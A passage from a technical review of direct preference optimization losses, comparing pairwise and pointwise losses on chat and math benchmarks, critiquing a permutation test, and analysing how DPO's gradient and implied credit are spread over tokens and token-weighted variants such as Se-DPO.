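On the math benchmarks, the pairwise lead was 0.8 points at 7B and 1.5 at 14B, much smaller than on chat, and it varied by test. On MATH-500, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss by at least 3 points at 14B, but on GSM8K the two groups scored about the same, and a pointwise loss, Cal-DPO, came first. No loss scored above 2.5% on AIME 2024 or 2025, the two hardest tests.

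Gorbatovski and colleagues' prompt-bias explanation predicts a gap only on medium tasks. But any difference in quality would produce the same pattern, because models that almost always pass or almost always fail a test have little room to differ. A ceiling effect may explain the near-tie on summarization, at around 91%.

### The permutation test

Gorbatovski and colleagues checked the Llama results with a one-sided permutation test. The test splits the eight scores into two groups of four in every possible way and counts how many splits give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

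| Test | 3B: pairwise lead | 3B: p | 8B: pairwise lead | 8B: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.49 | 0.057 | 5.13 | 0.014 |
| AlpacaEval 2, not length-controlled | 1.51 | 0.014 | 7.36 | 0.014 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 | 0.014 | 4.85 | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench | 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

Eight losses can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The test gives this value whenever all four pairwise losses rank above all four pointwise ones, no matter how small the gap is. On MT-Bench at 8B, the worst pairwise loss beat the best pointwise one by 0.06 points. The four rows aren't independent evidence, since they evaluate the same trained models, and the first two rows use the same answers.

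The larger lead without length control suggests that the pairwise models also wrote longer answers. Length control removes only that kind of judge bias.

At 3B, the result is mixed, with the two groups completely separated on two of the four tests. The relative gap on Arena-Hard may be no smaller than at 8B. The pairwise losses, IPO and SimPO, averaged 6.6% on Arena-Hard at 3B, while NCA and Cal-DPO averaged 5.0%. At 8B, the averages were 20.3% and 15.2%. The pairwise losses scored about a third higher at both sizes, so the gap may appear to grow with model size partly because scores are higher overall.

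The same test on the mathematics averages gives p-values of 3/70, or 0.043, at 7B and 0.014 at 14B. Gorbatovski and colleagues call the groups comparable at 7B, which seems slightly too cautious.

### Are there really eight different losses?

The permutation test treats the eight scores as separate pieces of evidence, which is doubtful because NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero are nearly the same loss as tuned. All three are almost linear at the values of $\beta$ that worked best on the 8B model. If the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods change by −50 and −150, as in the earlier example, the coefficient ratios are only 1.05 for NCA and APO-Zero and 1.13 for Cal-DPO. Each loss therefore pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with nearly equal and constant strength. Adam largely cancels differences in the overall size of the gradient, and all three losses did best at the same learning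 rate, $3\times10^{-7}$. Their AlpacaEval 2 scores are 23.15%, 23.21% and 23.19%.

Counting these three as one leaves four pairwise losses and two pointwise ones. Six losses can be split into groups of four and two in only 15 ways, so the smallest possible p-value rises to 0.067.

The groups also differ in length normalization, which is used by two of the four pairwise losses but only one of the pointwise losses. DPO and IPO had their best 8B runs at the highest learning rate searched, $10^{-6}$, while the three near-identical pointwise losses did best at the lowest. Both sets of losses may do better at learning rates outside the searched range.

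The opposite learning rates suggest another explanation for the gap. DPO's coefficients shrink as a pair's margin grows, so DPO may tolerate a higher learning rate than a loss with constant coefficients before the updates damage the model. This explanation fits the 8B results but not the mathematics results at 14B, where ORPO did very well with $\beta=0.005$, a value at which the sigmoid hardly shrinks the coefficients.

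The cleanest comparisons keep the reward score fixed and change only how the loss combines the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. ORPO and ASFT without their SFT terms form one such pair, and Gorbatovski and colleagues built two more from the AlphaPO and forward-KL scores. The pairwise version scored higher in all six mathematics comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.6 points at 7B and by 0.9 to 2.4 points at 14B. The AlphaPO pair isn't perfectly matched, because the tuned value of $\alpha$ at 14B was 2 for the pairwise version and 0.5 for the pointwise one.

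The ORPO and ASFT results are hard to reconcile with the formulas. For small $\beta$, both losses are approximately a constant minus $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(o_w-o_l)$, so they have nearly the same gradient. Both searches at 14B included $\beta=0.01$, where this approximation is accurate to within a few percent as long as the log-odds stay between −5 and 5. ORPO's best score was 32.8%, at $\beta=0.005$. ASFT should have scored close to that at $\beta=0.01$, unless ORPO's score falls sharply between 0.005 and 0.01, but ASFT's best reported score is 30.8%, at $\beta=0.5$. This gap of about 2 points is larger than the whole pairwise lead at 14B, and it could come from variation between runs or from differences in the code or in how settings were selected.

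Gorbatovski and colleagues found that pairwise losses gave clearly better chat scores than pointwise losses on two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. This finding is limited to the models, data and search ranges they tested, so it supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses is the primary determinant of quality. The gap in mathematics was smaller, and repeated training runs with the best settings would show how much of it is real.

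### Pointwise losses that did not trail

Chen and colleagues studied different pointwise losses and got mostly the opposite ranking. The next table gives average scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning for Pythia-2.8B, without and with their reward calibration. TI-DPO is a version of DPO that weights tokens unequally, and DIL-UKL and DIL-LSIF are related to DIL-BCE.

| Loss | Type | Without calibration | With calibration |
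|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.91 | 28.77 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 26.70 | 28.98 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 26.54 | 28.84 |
| TI-DPO | Pairwise | 27.13 | 28.44 |
| DIL-BCE | Pointwise | 28.30 | 28.72 |
| DIL-UKL | Pointwise | 28.30 | 28.55 |
| DIL-LSIF | Pointwise | 27.36 | 28.78 |
| DDRO | Pointwise | 29.63 | 28.28 |

Without calibration, all four pointwise losses in the table beat all four pairwise ones. CPO, which adds an SFT term to a pairwise loss and isn't in the table, is an exception, averaging 29.17, above every pointwise loss except DDRO. For the eight losses in the table, Gorbatovski and colleagues' permutation test would again give a p-value of 0.014, this time favoring pointwise losses. A low p-value from this test in one experiment therefore doesn't show that the same difference will appear in another.

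Tuning is one likely reason for the disagreement. Chen and colleagues used a single learning rate for all losses on each model, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best learning rate differed by a factor of three between losses. On Pythia, calibration removes the pointwise lead and leaves the four pairwise losses in the table 0.2 points ahead on average. Since calibration only rescales two coefficients, unsuitable settings may have caused the original gap.

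The benchmarks differ as well. Knowledge tests mostly show whether preference training has damaged a model, while chat tests show whether judges like its answers better, so a loss could do well on one and badly on the other. Preference training nearly tripled the 8B model's AlpacaEval 2 score in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, but even the successful runs barely changed the benchmark scores in Chen and colleagues' Mistral experiments. Those Mistral models may have learned little, because their learning rate, $3\times10^{-7}$, is low for training small adapters.

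The two studies have no pointwise loss in common, which may be the most important difference between them. DIL-BCE keeps the chosen likelihood up because its coefficients react strongly to small changes. At $\tilde z_w=-1$ and $\tilde z_l=-5$, its chosen coefficient is 109 times its rejected one. NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero, at the small values of $\beta$ that worked best on the 8B model, keep a ratio close to 1, as DPO does, so nothing in their coefficients would keep the chosen likelihood higher than DPO does. Their poor chat scores are therefore not evidence against losses like DIL-BCE. We also can't infer from DIL-BCE's stable likelihoods how well it would do on chat. Adding a tunable $\beta$ to DIL-BCE and running it under Gorbatovski and colleagues' protocol would test its chat performance directly.

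Even in Chen and colleagues' results, good likelihoods don't guarantee high scores, which agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding. DDRO did well on Pythia despite its poor likelihoods. On Qwen2.5-7B, DIL-BCE's likelihoods were fairly stable, but its uncalibrated average of 43.72 was the lowest of the seven losses tested. The other six averaged between 44.80 and 45.52.

### Fixed pairs and fresh samples

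Both studies train on fixed pairs, and Gorbatovski and colleagues limit their conclusions to this setting. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments by Tang and colleagues (2024) that compared offline methods with methods that sample new responses during training. Performance eventually fell with both kinds of method as the model moved further from the reference model, but it fell more with the offline methods. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the difference.

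Nguyen and colleagues offer an explanation based on DPO's loss near a margin of zero:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}\approx\log2-\frac{\beta}{2}\tilde m+\frac{\beta^2}{8}\tilde m^2.$$

The linear term increases the margin and the squared term holds it back. If both responses are fresh, independent samples from the current model, the average gradient of $\tfrac12\tilde m^2$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde z_1-\tilde z_2)(s_1-s_2)\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde z\,s]=2\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

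The mixed terms vanish when the samples are drawn fresh from the model being trained, because the log-likelihood gradient then averages to zero, as in the policy-gradient derivation. The squared term therefore acts as a KL penalty. If the samples come from the reference model instead, the mixed terms remain, and the equality fails once the trained model differs from the reference. The squared term then limits the margins of the recorded pairs but doesn't directly limit how much probability moves to responses outside the data.

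Nguyen and colleagues argue that one of the leftover terms pushes down both responses in a pair. That term does so on its own, but the full squared term depends only on the margin, so its gradient coefficients on the two responses are equal and opposite. Both responses can still lose probability, but only because their gradients overlap.

A ranking of losses trained on fixed pairs may change when they are trained on fresh samples, because fresh samples provide some of the restraint that must come from the coefficients in an offline loss.

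### Changing the data instead of the loss

A different kind of experiment keeps the loss fixed and changes the data. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. They first fine-tuned each model on GPT-4o's solutions, then trained it with DPO on 24,248 further prompts. The chosen response was always a GPT-4o solution that passed its tests, and the rejected one always failed at least one test. Within each model size, only the source of the rejected responses changed.

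Cai and colleagues found that smaller models' mistakes worked better as rejected responses than the student's own mistakes, which are the usual choice. All 18 combinations of a student and a smaller source model beat using the student's mistakes from either before or after fine-tuning. For a 14B student, replacing its own rejected responses step by step with those of a 1B Llama model raised the share of correct solutions from 59.73% to 63.28%. A similar replacement with Qwen2.5-3B responses raised it from 59.58% to 62.63%. Producing the smaller models' responses took between 1% and 50% of the estimated computation.

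One experiment tested where DPO's gain comes from by making the rejected responses progressively worse. Length-matched gibberish gave little improvement over continuing SFT on the chosen responses, except on the 7B student. Code written for a different prompt beat gibberish at every model size, by up to 1.28 points. With its tokens shuffled, that code still beat gibberish, by up to 0.73 points. Part of what DPO learns from a rejected response is evidently unrelated to the specific mistake in it.

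Rejected responses also worked better when they were less likely under the reference model. Cai and colleagues took eight candidates per prompt from the same source model and selected rejected responses with either low or high likelihood, matching the two sets on length and share of tests passed. With a 1.5B source model, the 14B student scored 63.14% when trained on the less likely responses and 61.88% when trained on the more likely ones.

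This does not fit well with Ren and Sutherland's squeezing argument, which treats unlikely rejected responses as the more harmful ones. It fits better with Razin and colleagues' result on similarity. A student's nearly correct response shares most of its content with the correct solution, so lowering its probability also pushes down the probability of the chosen response. Neither idea explains the full pattern, and Cai and colleagues report that none of likelihood trajectories, reward margins or reward calibration reproduces the ranking of the sources.

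The coefficients do explain why the data can matter so much. DPO gives every pair the same coefficient at the start, $\beta/2$, so its first average step is proportional to

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[s_w]-\mathbb{E}[s_l]\big).$$

A new source of rejected responses changes $\mathbb{E}[s_l]$ and therefore the direction of this step. In a simplified linear model of DPO, Cai and colleagues define a source's initial advantage as how far it moves the first step along the direction that most improves the task, and prove a lower bound on the gain. The error in the bound grows with the square of the total step size, so the bound guarantees that a helpful source improves the task only if training moves the model a short way. The initial advantage of a mixture of two sources is the weighted average of their individual advantages, which fits the steady rise in the 14B experiment.

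The reference-based losses in the worked comparison share the direction of their first gradient, so switching among them changes the model only through later steps. For short training runs, the data should therefore matter more than the choice among these losses. This argument doesn't settle the matter for real runs, which can move the likelihoods a long way, or for SimPO and ORPO, which have unequal coefficients from the start.

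Cai and colleagues also cite three studies of training data. Pan and colleagues (2026) found that the quality of the chosen responses often matters more than their contrast with the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues (2025) improved a model by training it on response pairs from weaker models. Li and Khashabi (2025) found that the effect of adding a model's own samples to its training data depends on the task.

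These results don't show whether the choice of data matters more than the choice of loss, because they come from different tasks and starting models. Changing the source of rejected responses changed the 14B student's code score by 3.6 points, while the best and worst of the eight tuned losses differed by 2.0 points in mathematics at 14B and by 7.4 on AlpacaEval 2 at 8B. An experiment that tested several losses with several sources of rejected responses, and tuned every combination, could settle the question. It would also show whether the best loss depends on the data. That seems likely, since a loss that keeps the chosen response's probability from falling should help more when the two responses are similar.

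## How the gradient is spread over tokens

A response's log-likelihood is a sum over its tokens, so its likelihood gradient is a sum as well. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$, the chosen response contributes

$$d_w s_w=d_w\sum_{t=1}^{n_w}g_t$$

to the update. DPO therefore gives every token of a response the same coefficient, whether the token is a comma or the word that made someone prefer the answer. The tokens still differ greatly in their effect, because the vectors $g_t$ differ in length and direction.

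### The gradient of one token

Let $u_j$ be the logit of token $j$ at some position and $p_j$ its probability after the softmax. If the response contains token $v$ there, then

$$\log p_v=u_v-\log\sum_j e^{u_j},\qquad \frac{\partial\log p_v}{\partial u_j}=\mathbf 1[j=v]-p_j.$$

The gradient with respect to the logits is $\mathbf 1_v-p$, where $\mathbf 1_v$ has a 1 at token $v$ and 0 elsewhere, and $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. The entry for $v$ is $1-p_v$, and the other entries add up to $-(1-p_v)$. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) measures the gradient's size by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, $2(1-p_v)$. This sum is 0.02 for a token with probability 0.99 and 1.98, or 99 times as large, for one with probability 0.01.

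The effect on the token's own log-probability grows with the squared length of this vector. With only two possible tokens, the squared length is $2(1-p_v)^2$, so a step of the same size raises the unlikely token's log-probability about 10,000 times as much as the likely token's.

A few surprising tokens can therefore make up most of a response's gradient. The chosen response in the worked pair has 100 tokens and a log-likelihood of −80. If 80 of those tokens had probability 0.99 and the other 20 had probability 0.019, the 20 would account for 96% of the total size by the measure above. The layers below the logits can change these proportions, but they can't amplify a tiny vector much unless the logits at that token are unusually sensitive to the parameters.

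The sign is reversed for rejected tokens. DPO pushes hardest on rejected tokens that are already unlikely, which triggers the squeezing effect. It barely pushes on a mistake the model makes with 99% confidence, unless the chosen response has a different token at the same point.

### A pair that differs in one word

Suppose the chosen response is "The shop is open today" and the rejected one is "The shop is closed today", with one token per word.

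The words "The shop is" follow the same text in both responses, so their gradients are identical. DPO adds one and subtracts the other with the same coefficient, so they cancel exactly. In CPO they only partly cancel, because at $\beta=0.1$ the chosen response's coefficient is at least 11 times the rejected response's, which leaves at least 10/11 of the chosen response's gradient on these words. SimPO divides each response's coefficient by its length, so the gradients cancel here only because both responses have five tokens.

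At the fourth word, the model makes the same prediction $p$ for both responses, and the difference between the two gradients is

$$(\mathbf 1_{\text{open}}-p)-(\mathbf 1_{\text{closed}}-p)=\mathbf 1_{\text{open}}-\mathbf 1_{\text{closed}}.$$

The predicted probabilities cancel, so the push has length $\sqrt2$ no matter how confident the model was in "closed". DPO therefore corrects a confident mistake when the chosen response has a different token at the same position.

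The last word is the same again, but it now follows different text. The table gives invented probabilities for three possible next words and the difference between the two gradients.

| Next word | After "open" | After "closed" | Chosen gradient minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| today | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| now | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| again | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

If both contexts shared these changes fully, the step would make "today" less likely in both, although the chosen response contains it. How much they share depends on the model. Suppose training changes only the output layer. A change made in one context then carries over to another in proportion to the dot product of their hidden representations $h$. If these have equal norms and cosine similarity $\kappa$, the log-probability of "today" changes by $0.14-0.27\kappa$ in the chosen response and by $0.27\kappa-0.54$ in the rejected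 one, ignoring a common factor and the effects of other positions. So "today" loses probability in the chosen response when $\kappa$ exceeds 0.52.

### Opposing tokens inside overlapping responses

Yuan and colleagues prove a result for pairs of this kind, in which the responses differ in a single token in the middle. After one small DPO step, the chosen tokens before the difference keep their log-probabilities and the differing token gains. The tokens after it lose, so a longer shared ending lowers the whole response further. The gain at the differing token is proportional to $1-p_w+p_l$, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens there. (The main text prints the last two terms with the wrong signs, but the appendix has them right.)

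The decrease at later chosen tokens depends on two assumptions. The first is that each later token is more likely after the chosen text than after the rejected text, while every alternative is less likely. Yuan and colleagues take this assumption from the paper that introduced DPOP. The table above satisfies it, but if we swap its two columns of probabilities, the chosen response's "today" gains 0.27 at $\kappa=1$ instead of losing 0.13. The second assumption is implicit in the proof, which subtracts the two responses' logit gradients position by position as if they belonged to the same parameters, corresponding to $\kappa=1$. If each context had its own logits, later chosen tokens would always gain.

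Yuan and colleagues' single-token result shows how strongly the gradients for the differing tokens oppose each other. If the hidden representations are frozen and the model spreads its prediction evenly over $M$ tokens, the two gradients have a dot product of $-\|h\|^2/M$ and a cosine similarity of $-1/(M-1)$. They point in exactly opposite directions if $M=2$, but at $M=51$ the similarity is only −0.02.

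Without the even spread, the dot product is

$$\|h\|^2\Big(\sum_j p_j^2-p_w-p_l\Big),$$

which can be positive. If the two tokens have probability 0.01 each and a third has 0.98, their cosine similarity is 0.48, because raising either token means pushing down the same favorite. Deciding tokens therefore don't always oppose each other. DPO still raises one and lowers the other in this model, since the part they share cancels.

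A large overlap between whole responses can hide opposing gradients at the tokens where they differ. Suppose the differing tokens' gradients each have squared length 1 and a dot product of −0.5, and the shared words before them add a gradient of squared length 20 at right angles to both. The cosine similarity of the whole responses' gradients is then $19.5/21=0.93$, but a DPO step still raises the chosen log-likelihood and lowers the rejected one by equal amounts. Shared words matter more for losses that give the two responses different coefficients. Here, both likelihoods move in the right direction only if the ratio of the coefficients is between 0.93 and 1.08, so even a modest difference between them would make one likelihood move the wrong way.

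Even with cancellation, the shared words' probabilities can change in a real model, because the update for the differing word also changes parameters that those words use. In Yuan and colleagues' evenly spread model, this side effect outweighs the direct effect if the magnitude of the dot product between the shared words' total gradient and the difference of the deciding gradients exceeds $\|h\|^2$. They expect this to happen more often when the shared beginning is long.

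In their GPT-2 sentiment experiment, they tested the theory on tweets with four styles of response:

| Style | Chosen response for a positive tweet |
|---|---|
| Single token | Positive |
| Short ending | Positive sentiment |
| Long ending | Positive sentiment based on my judgement |
| Beginning and ending | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement |

The rejected response had the opposite label. Among the first three styles, the chosen log-likelihood rose only for single tokens. It fell for the two styles with an ending, and fell more with the long ending than with the short one. The similarity of the whole-response gradients soon turned negative for single tokens, but was positive for the other two styles and higher with the longer ending. These results all fit the token-level theory, whereas the whole-response condition wrongly predicted that the chosen log-likelihood would rise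 for the two styles with an ending.

For the fourth style, Yuan and colleagues plotted the gradient similarity of individual tokens in one example. It was below 0 for "positive" and "negative" and much higher for the matching words, close to 1 in some cases. The similarity for "It has a" must be exactly 1 because the context is the same, so only the matching words after the label are informative.

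### Different words with the same meaning

Tokens at different positions overlap too. The worked pair, with 100 and 200 tokens, has 20,000 combinations of a chosen and a rejected token. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, adapt a formula for this from the earlier work on unintentional unalignment. When only the output layer changes, the overlap between token $a$ in one context and token $b$ in another is

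$$g\cdot g'=(h\cdot h')\Big(\mathbf 1[a=b]-p'_a-p_b+\sum_j p_jp'_j\Big),$$

where $h$ and $p$ belong to the first context and $h'$ and $p'$ to the second. If the hidden representations have a positive dot product, as nearly all did in the earlier measurements, two occurrences of the same token always support each other. Two different tokens tend to work against each other when each is likely in the other's context, which is typical of synonyms.

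This affects how well DPO's reward score, $\beta\tilde z$, ranks answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing, using four handwritten responses of each kind. The score ranked every pair of these responses correctly. On paraphrases it was right only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A reward model with a separate output for the reward, trained on the same data, got all of them right. The formula suggests that the ranking reversed because making one phrase of agreement more likely takes probability from other phrases of agreement, and suppressing one phrase of disagreement gives probability to others.

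The failure occurs only when the wording changes. When Razin, Lin and colleagues trained on general chat data and tested on mathematics and code, DPO's score matched or outperformed the explicit reward model.

### The per-token log-ratio as an advantage

DPO's reward score is also a sum over tokens, with terms

$$\hat r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

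*From $r$ to $Q^*$* interprets these terms by treating text generation as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and choosing a token always appends it to the state. Each choice has a reward $r(s_t,y_t)$, and people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to the sum of these rewards over each response. Both responses start from the same prompt and finish with an end token, after which no further reward follows.

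Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state, meaning the best expected future reward after subtracting the KL penalty. For the optimal model $\pi^*$, the paper shows that

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,y_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

The right side is the token's advantage, which is how much choosing the token improves the prospects. When we sum the terms over a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus $V^*$ of the prompt. This $V^*$ is DPO's offset $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels between the two responses.

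A small example shows how credit can reach an early token. Let $\beta=1$, and let the reference model choose first between A and B and then between C and D, always with equal probability. Only the response "A C" earns a reward, which is 2 and comes at the end. The optimal model picks A with probability 0.81 and then C with probability 0.88. The log-ratios are 0.48 for A and 0.57 for C, so A gets almost half the credit because the reward can only be reached through it.

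### Why the loss doesn't settle the split

The advantage interpretation holds for the optimal model, which training has to find from comparisons of whole responses. We can change the token rewards in the example without changing any total, by assigning 1 to A, 1 to a following C and −1 to a following D. The comparisons and the optimal model stay the same, so we can't tell from the labels which token earned the reward. *RED* (2024) concludes from this equivalence that DPO can implicitly carry out any redistribution of reward over tokens, and suggests that this may help explain why DPO works. However, being able to represent every redistribution doesn't guarantee that training will find a useful one.

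In principle, the optimal model's token log-ratios are unique. If we knew the correct total log-ratio for every possible response, we would know every response's probability and therefore every next-token probability. But a preference dataset covers only a few responses per prompt, and DPO's loss for each pair depends only on the difference between the two responses' totals.

In the shop example, a model can reach a reference-adjusted margin of 2 by raising the probability of "open" from 0.20 to 0.54 and lowering that of "closed" from 0.20 to 0.07. It can also keep both probabilities at 0.20 and lower the probability of "today" after "closed" from 0.40 to 0.05. The loss is the same, but the second model still generates "closed" with probability 0.20.

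Gradient descent favors the first solution here. In the output-layer model, the first step widens the gap between "open" and "closed" by 2 units, and the gap between the two occurrences of "today" by $0.68-0.54\kappa$. For $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, the deciding word therefore gets at least 75% of the growth in the margin. But if 20 words like "today" followed it, they would together get between 58% and 87% of the growth. So DPO can find the deciding word when two responses are nearly identical, but this gives little reason to expect the same for two long answers that diverge early, where credit has to come from regularities across many pairs.

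Even a correct split wouldn't focus DPO's training on the important tokens, because the coefficient depends only on the two totals.

### Where the implied credit falls

*From $r$ to $Q^*$* supports its claim that DPO learns credit assignment with a few annotated examples. In one, a Pythia-2.8B model trained on TL;DR summaries scored a correct summary of a post about a job offer, then a version in which the offer was changed from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The per-token log-ratios changed at the incorrect words and stayed about the same elsewhere. This is encouraging, but errors inserted into a short, otherwise identical text are an easy test of credit assignment.

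The paper also generated summaries with beam search, keeping the five most likely partial summaries at each step. This improved win rates by 10–15% over ordinary generation, as one would expect if the model's probabilities reflect future reward. Running the same search on the SFT model would show how much of the gain comes from DPO.

*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GSM8K in which DPO's per-token scores were high on line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect solution, but not on important amounts such as "$7" and "$133". Weight on a line break can make sense when the break carries structure, as in a poem, but it is harder to justify in arithmetic.

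The softmax gradient may explain such misplaced weight. Raising a token's logit by 0.1 raises its log-probability by about 0.1 if its probability is 0.01, but by only 0.001 if its probability is 0.99. Log-ratios therefore move most easily where the model is unsure, whether or not the token matters. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) reports measurements consistent with this. Tokens' log-ratios varied more between checkpoints in the second half of training at positions where the reference model was more uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

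They also found that the implied credit changes during training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback samples and followed 200 diagnostic samples over 15 checkpoints. Only 56% of the tokens with the largest log-ratios early in training were still in that group late in training. If the group is the top fifth of tokens, as in their plots, the overlap expected by chance is 20%, so the early ranking only partly predicted the late one.

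Zhao, Wang and Wu infer that the weight on punctuation reflects an early stage of training rather than an inherent flaw, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They show that the ranking becomes more similar to the final one over time, which is bound to happen as the checkpoints approach the last one, and a stable ranking can still be wrong. Chen, Yang and colleagues' DPO model had also trained for a full epoch, as Zhao, Wang and Wu's had.

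A more practical test is to use the per-token scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Chen, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct this way, using reward models based on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They compared DPO's scores with a single reward for the whole response and with their own Q-RM, a separate model that learns token scores from the same preferences but doesn't also have to generate text. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm.

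| Reward | PPO: GSM8K | PPO: MATH | REINFORCE: GSM8K | REINFORCE: MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 66.26 | 27.22 | 67.55 | 29.60 |
| DPO, per token | 68.67 | 27.39 | 68.54 | 26.55 |
| Q-RM, per token | 72.23 | 32.95 | 72.10 | 34.45 |

DPO's token scores did better than the whole-response reward in three of the four comparisons, by at most 2.4 points, and worse in the fourth, by 3 points. They seem to contain some useful information about which tokens deserve credit, though much less than Q-RM's. Yet on GSM8K, DPO's summed score was better than Q-RM's at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, so a more accurate total didn't mean that credit was better divided among the tokens.

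## Losses that weight tokens unequally

DPO's per-token reward scores contain some information about which tokens matter, but its loss multiplies every token's gradient by the same coefficient. Several methods instead give each token its own weight. If $\omega_t$ is the weight of token $t$ and $g_t$ the gradient of its log-probability, a response's log-likelihood and likelihood gradient become

$$z^\omega=\sum_t\omega_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad s^\omega=\sum_t\omega_t\,g_t.$$

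With every weight at 1, these are the ordinary versions.

### What weights do to the update

Suppose we put the weighted log-likelihoods into DPO, weight the reference model's log-probabilities the same way and treat the weights as constants. The update is then

$$-\nabla_\theta L=d\,(s_w^\omega-s_l^\omega),\qquad d=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\tilde m^\omega),$$

where $\tilde m^\omega$ is the weighted margin. Chen and colleagues derive this for TI-DPO, so its row in their coefficient table is identical to DPO's. At the start of training even the values agree, since both margins are zero. The first steps of the two methods differ only in the vectors, which the coefficients don't describe.

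In general, no choice of $d_w$ and $d_l$ can reproduce this change. For example, if a response has two tokens with gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, its likelihood gradient is $(1,1)$. Weighting the tokens by 1.5 and 0.5 gives $(1.5,\,0.5)$, which isn't a multiple of $(1,1)$.

In the earlier pair, "The shop is open today" and "The shop is closed today", giving "open" and "closed" a weight of 2 and the other words 0.75 keeps the average weight at 1. The gradient that separates "open" from "closed" doubles, and the gradient at "today", which can lower the chosen response's likelihood, shrinks by a quarter. The gradients for "The shop is" still cancel, but only because each word has the same weight in both responses. If these words had a weight of 1 in the chosen response and 0.5 in the rejected one, half of their chosen gradient would remain, and training would partly teach the model to imitate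 them, as CPO does.

### Where the weights come from

TIS-DPO and cDPO compare each token's probability under two models, one prompted or trained to answer well and the other to answer badly. SePO trains a model with DPO on part of the data and compares it with the reference model. OTPO needs no extra model because it uses distances between the hidden states of the tokens in the two responses.

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes token weights from attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens. Its method, AttentionPO, prompts the starting model to compare the two responses and name the better one with a single letter. A token's weight is the attention it receives from that letter in the last layer, averaged over the two orders in which the responses can be shown. This takes two extra forward passes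 per pair.

TI-DPO, from *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), weights each token by combining an estimate of how strongly the model's output depends on it with a fixed bell curve over positions. It also adds a triplet loss, a penalty based on distances to the chosen and rejected responses, which adds more terms to the gradient. Chen and colleagues' derivation covers only the weighted DPO part.

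The derivation of DPO doesn't carry over to weighted tokens, because a weighted sum of log-ratios is generally not the log-ratio of two probability distributions. Huang and colleagues start from an RLHF objective with a different KL penalty for each token, which they can't solve exactly. They bound the distance between their approximate solution and the true optimum, and the bound grows with the largest deviation of a weight from 1. For the first of their two models, the largest weight in a chosen response is typically around 33. At that size, the bound exceeds the largest possible distance unless every token's log-probability changes by at most about 0.00003, so it doesn't usefully limit the error in real training runs.

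### Se-DPO: weights from the model's changing rewards

Zhao, Wang and Wu, who found that the tokens with the largest DPO log-ratios change during training, recompute the weights at every step. Their method, Se-DPO, takes two numbers for each token. One is the size of its DPO reward, $\hat r_t=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The other is the entropy $H_t$ of the reference model's next-token distribution, which is high where that model is unsure. A tiny network $f$ with 65 parameters turns the two into a positive number, and dividing by the response's average gives the weight $c_t$:

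$$c_t=\frac{f(|\hat r_t|,H_t)}{\operatorname{mean}_{t'}f(|\hat r_{t'}|,H_{t'})},\qquad L=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t c_t^{w}\,\hat r_t^{w}-\sum_t c_t^{l}\,\hat r_t^{l}\Big)$$

All rewards start at zero, so the method keeps every weight at 1 for about the first 4% of training. After that, the same loss trains both the language model and the network.

A statistical argument motivates the two inputs. Suppose each measured reward is a true reward $r_t^*$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. If we fix $\sum_t c_t|r_t^*|$, the weights that minimize the variance of the weighted sum are

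$$c_t\propto\frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

Tokens with large and reliable rewards therefore get the most weight. The true values are unknown, so Zhao, Wang and Wu use $|\hat r_t|$ and $H_t$ as stand-ins, and the network learns how to combine them.

However, the condition does not depend on the signs of the rewards. A token with a negative reward in the chosen response reduces the margin, but the formula still gives it a positive weight. If the condition instead fixed $\sum_t c_t r_t^*$ for that response, the best nonnegative weight for such a token would be zero.

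Their derivation of the loss also has a gap. It gives each token its own KL price $\beta_t$ and defines $c_t=\beta/\beta_t$, so that a high weight means more freedom to move away from the reference model. The token's reward is then

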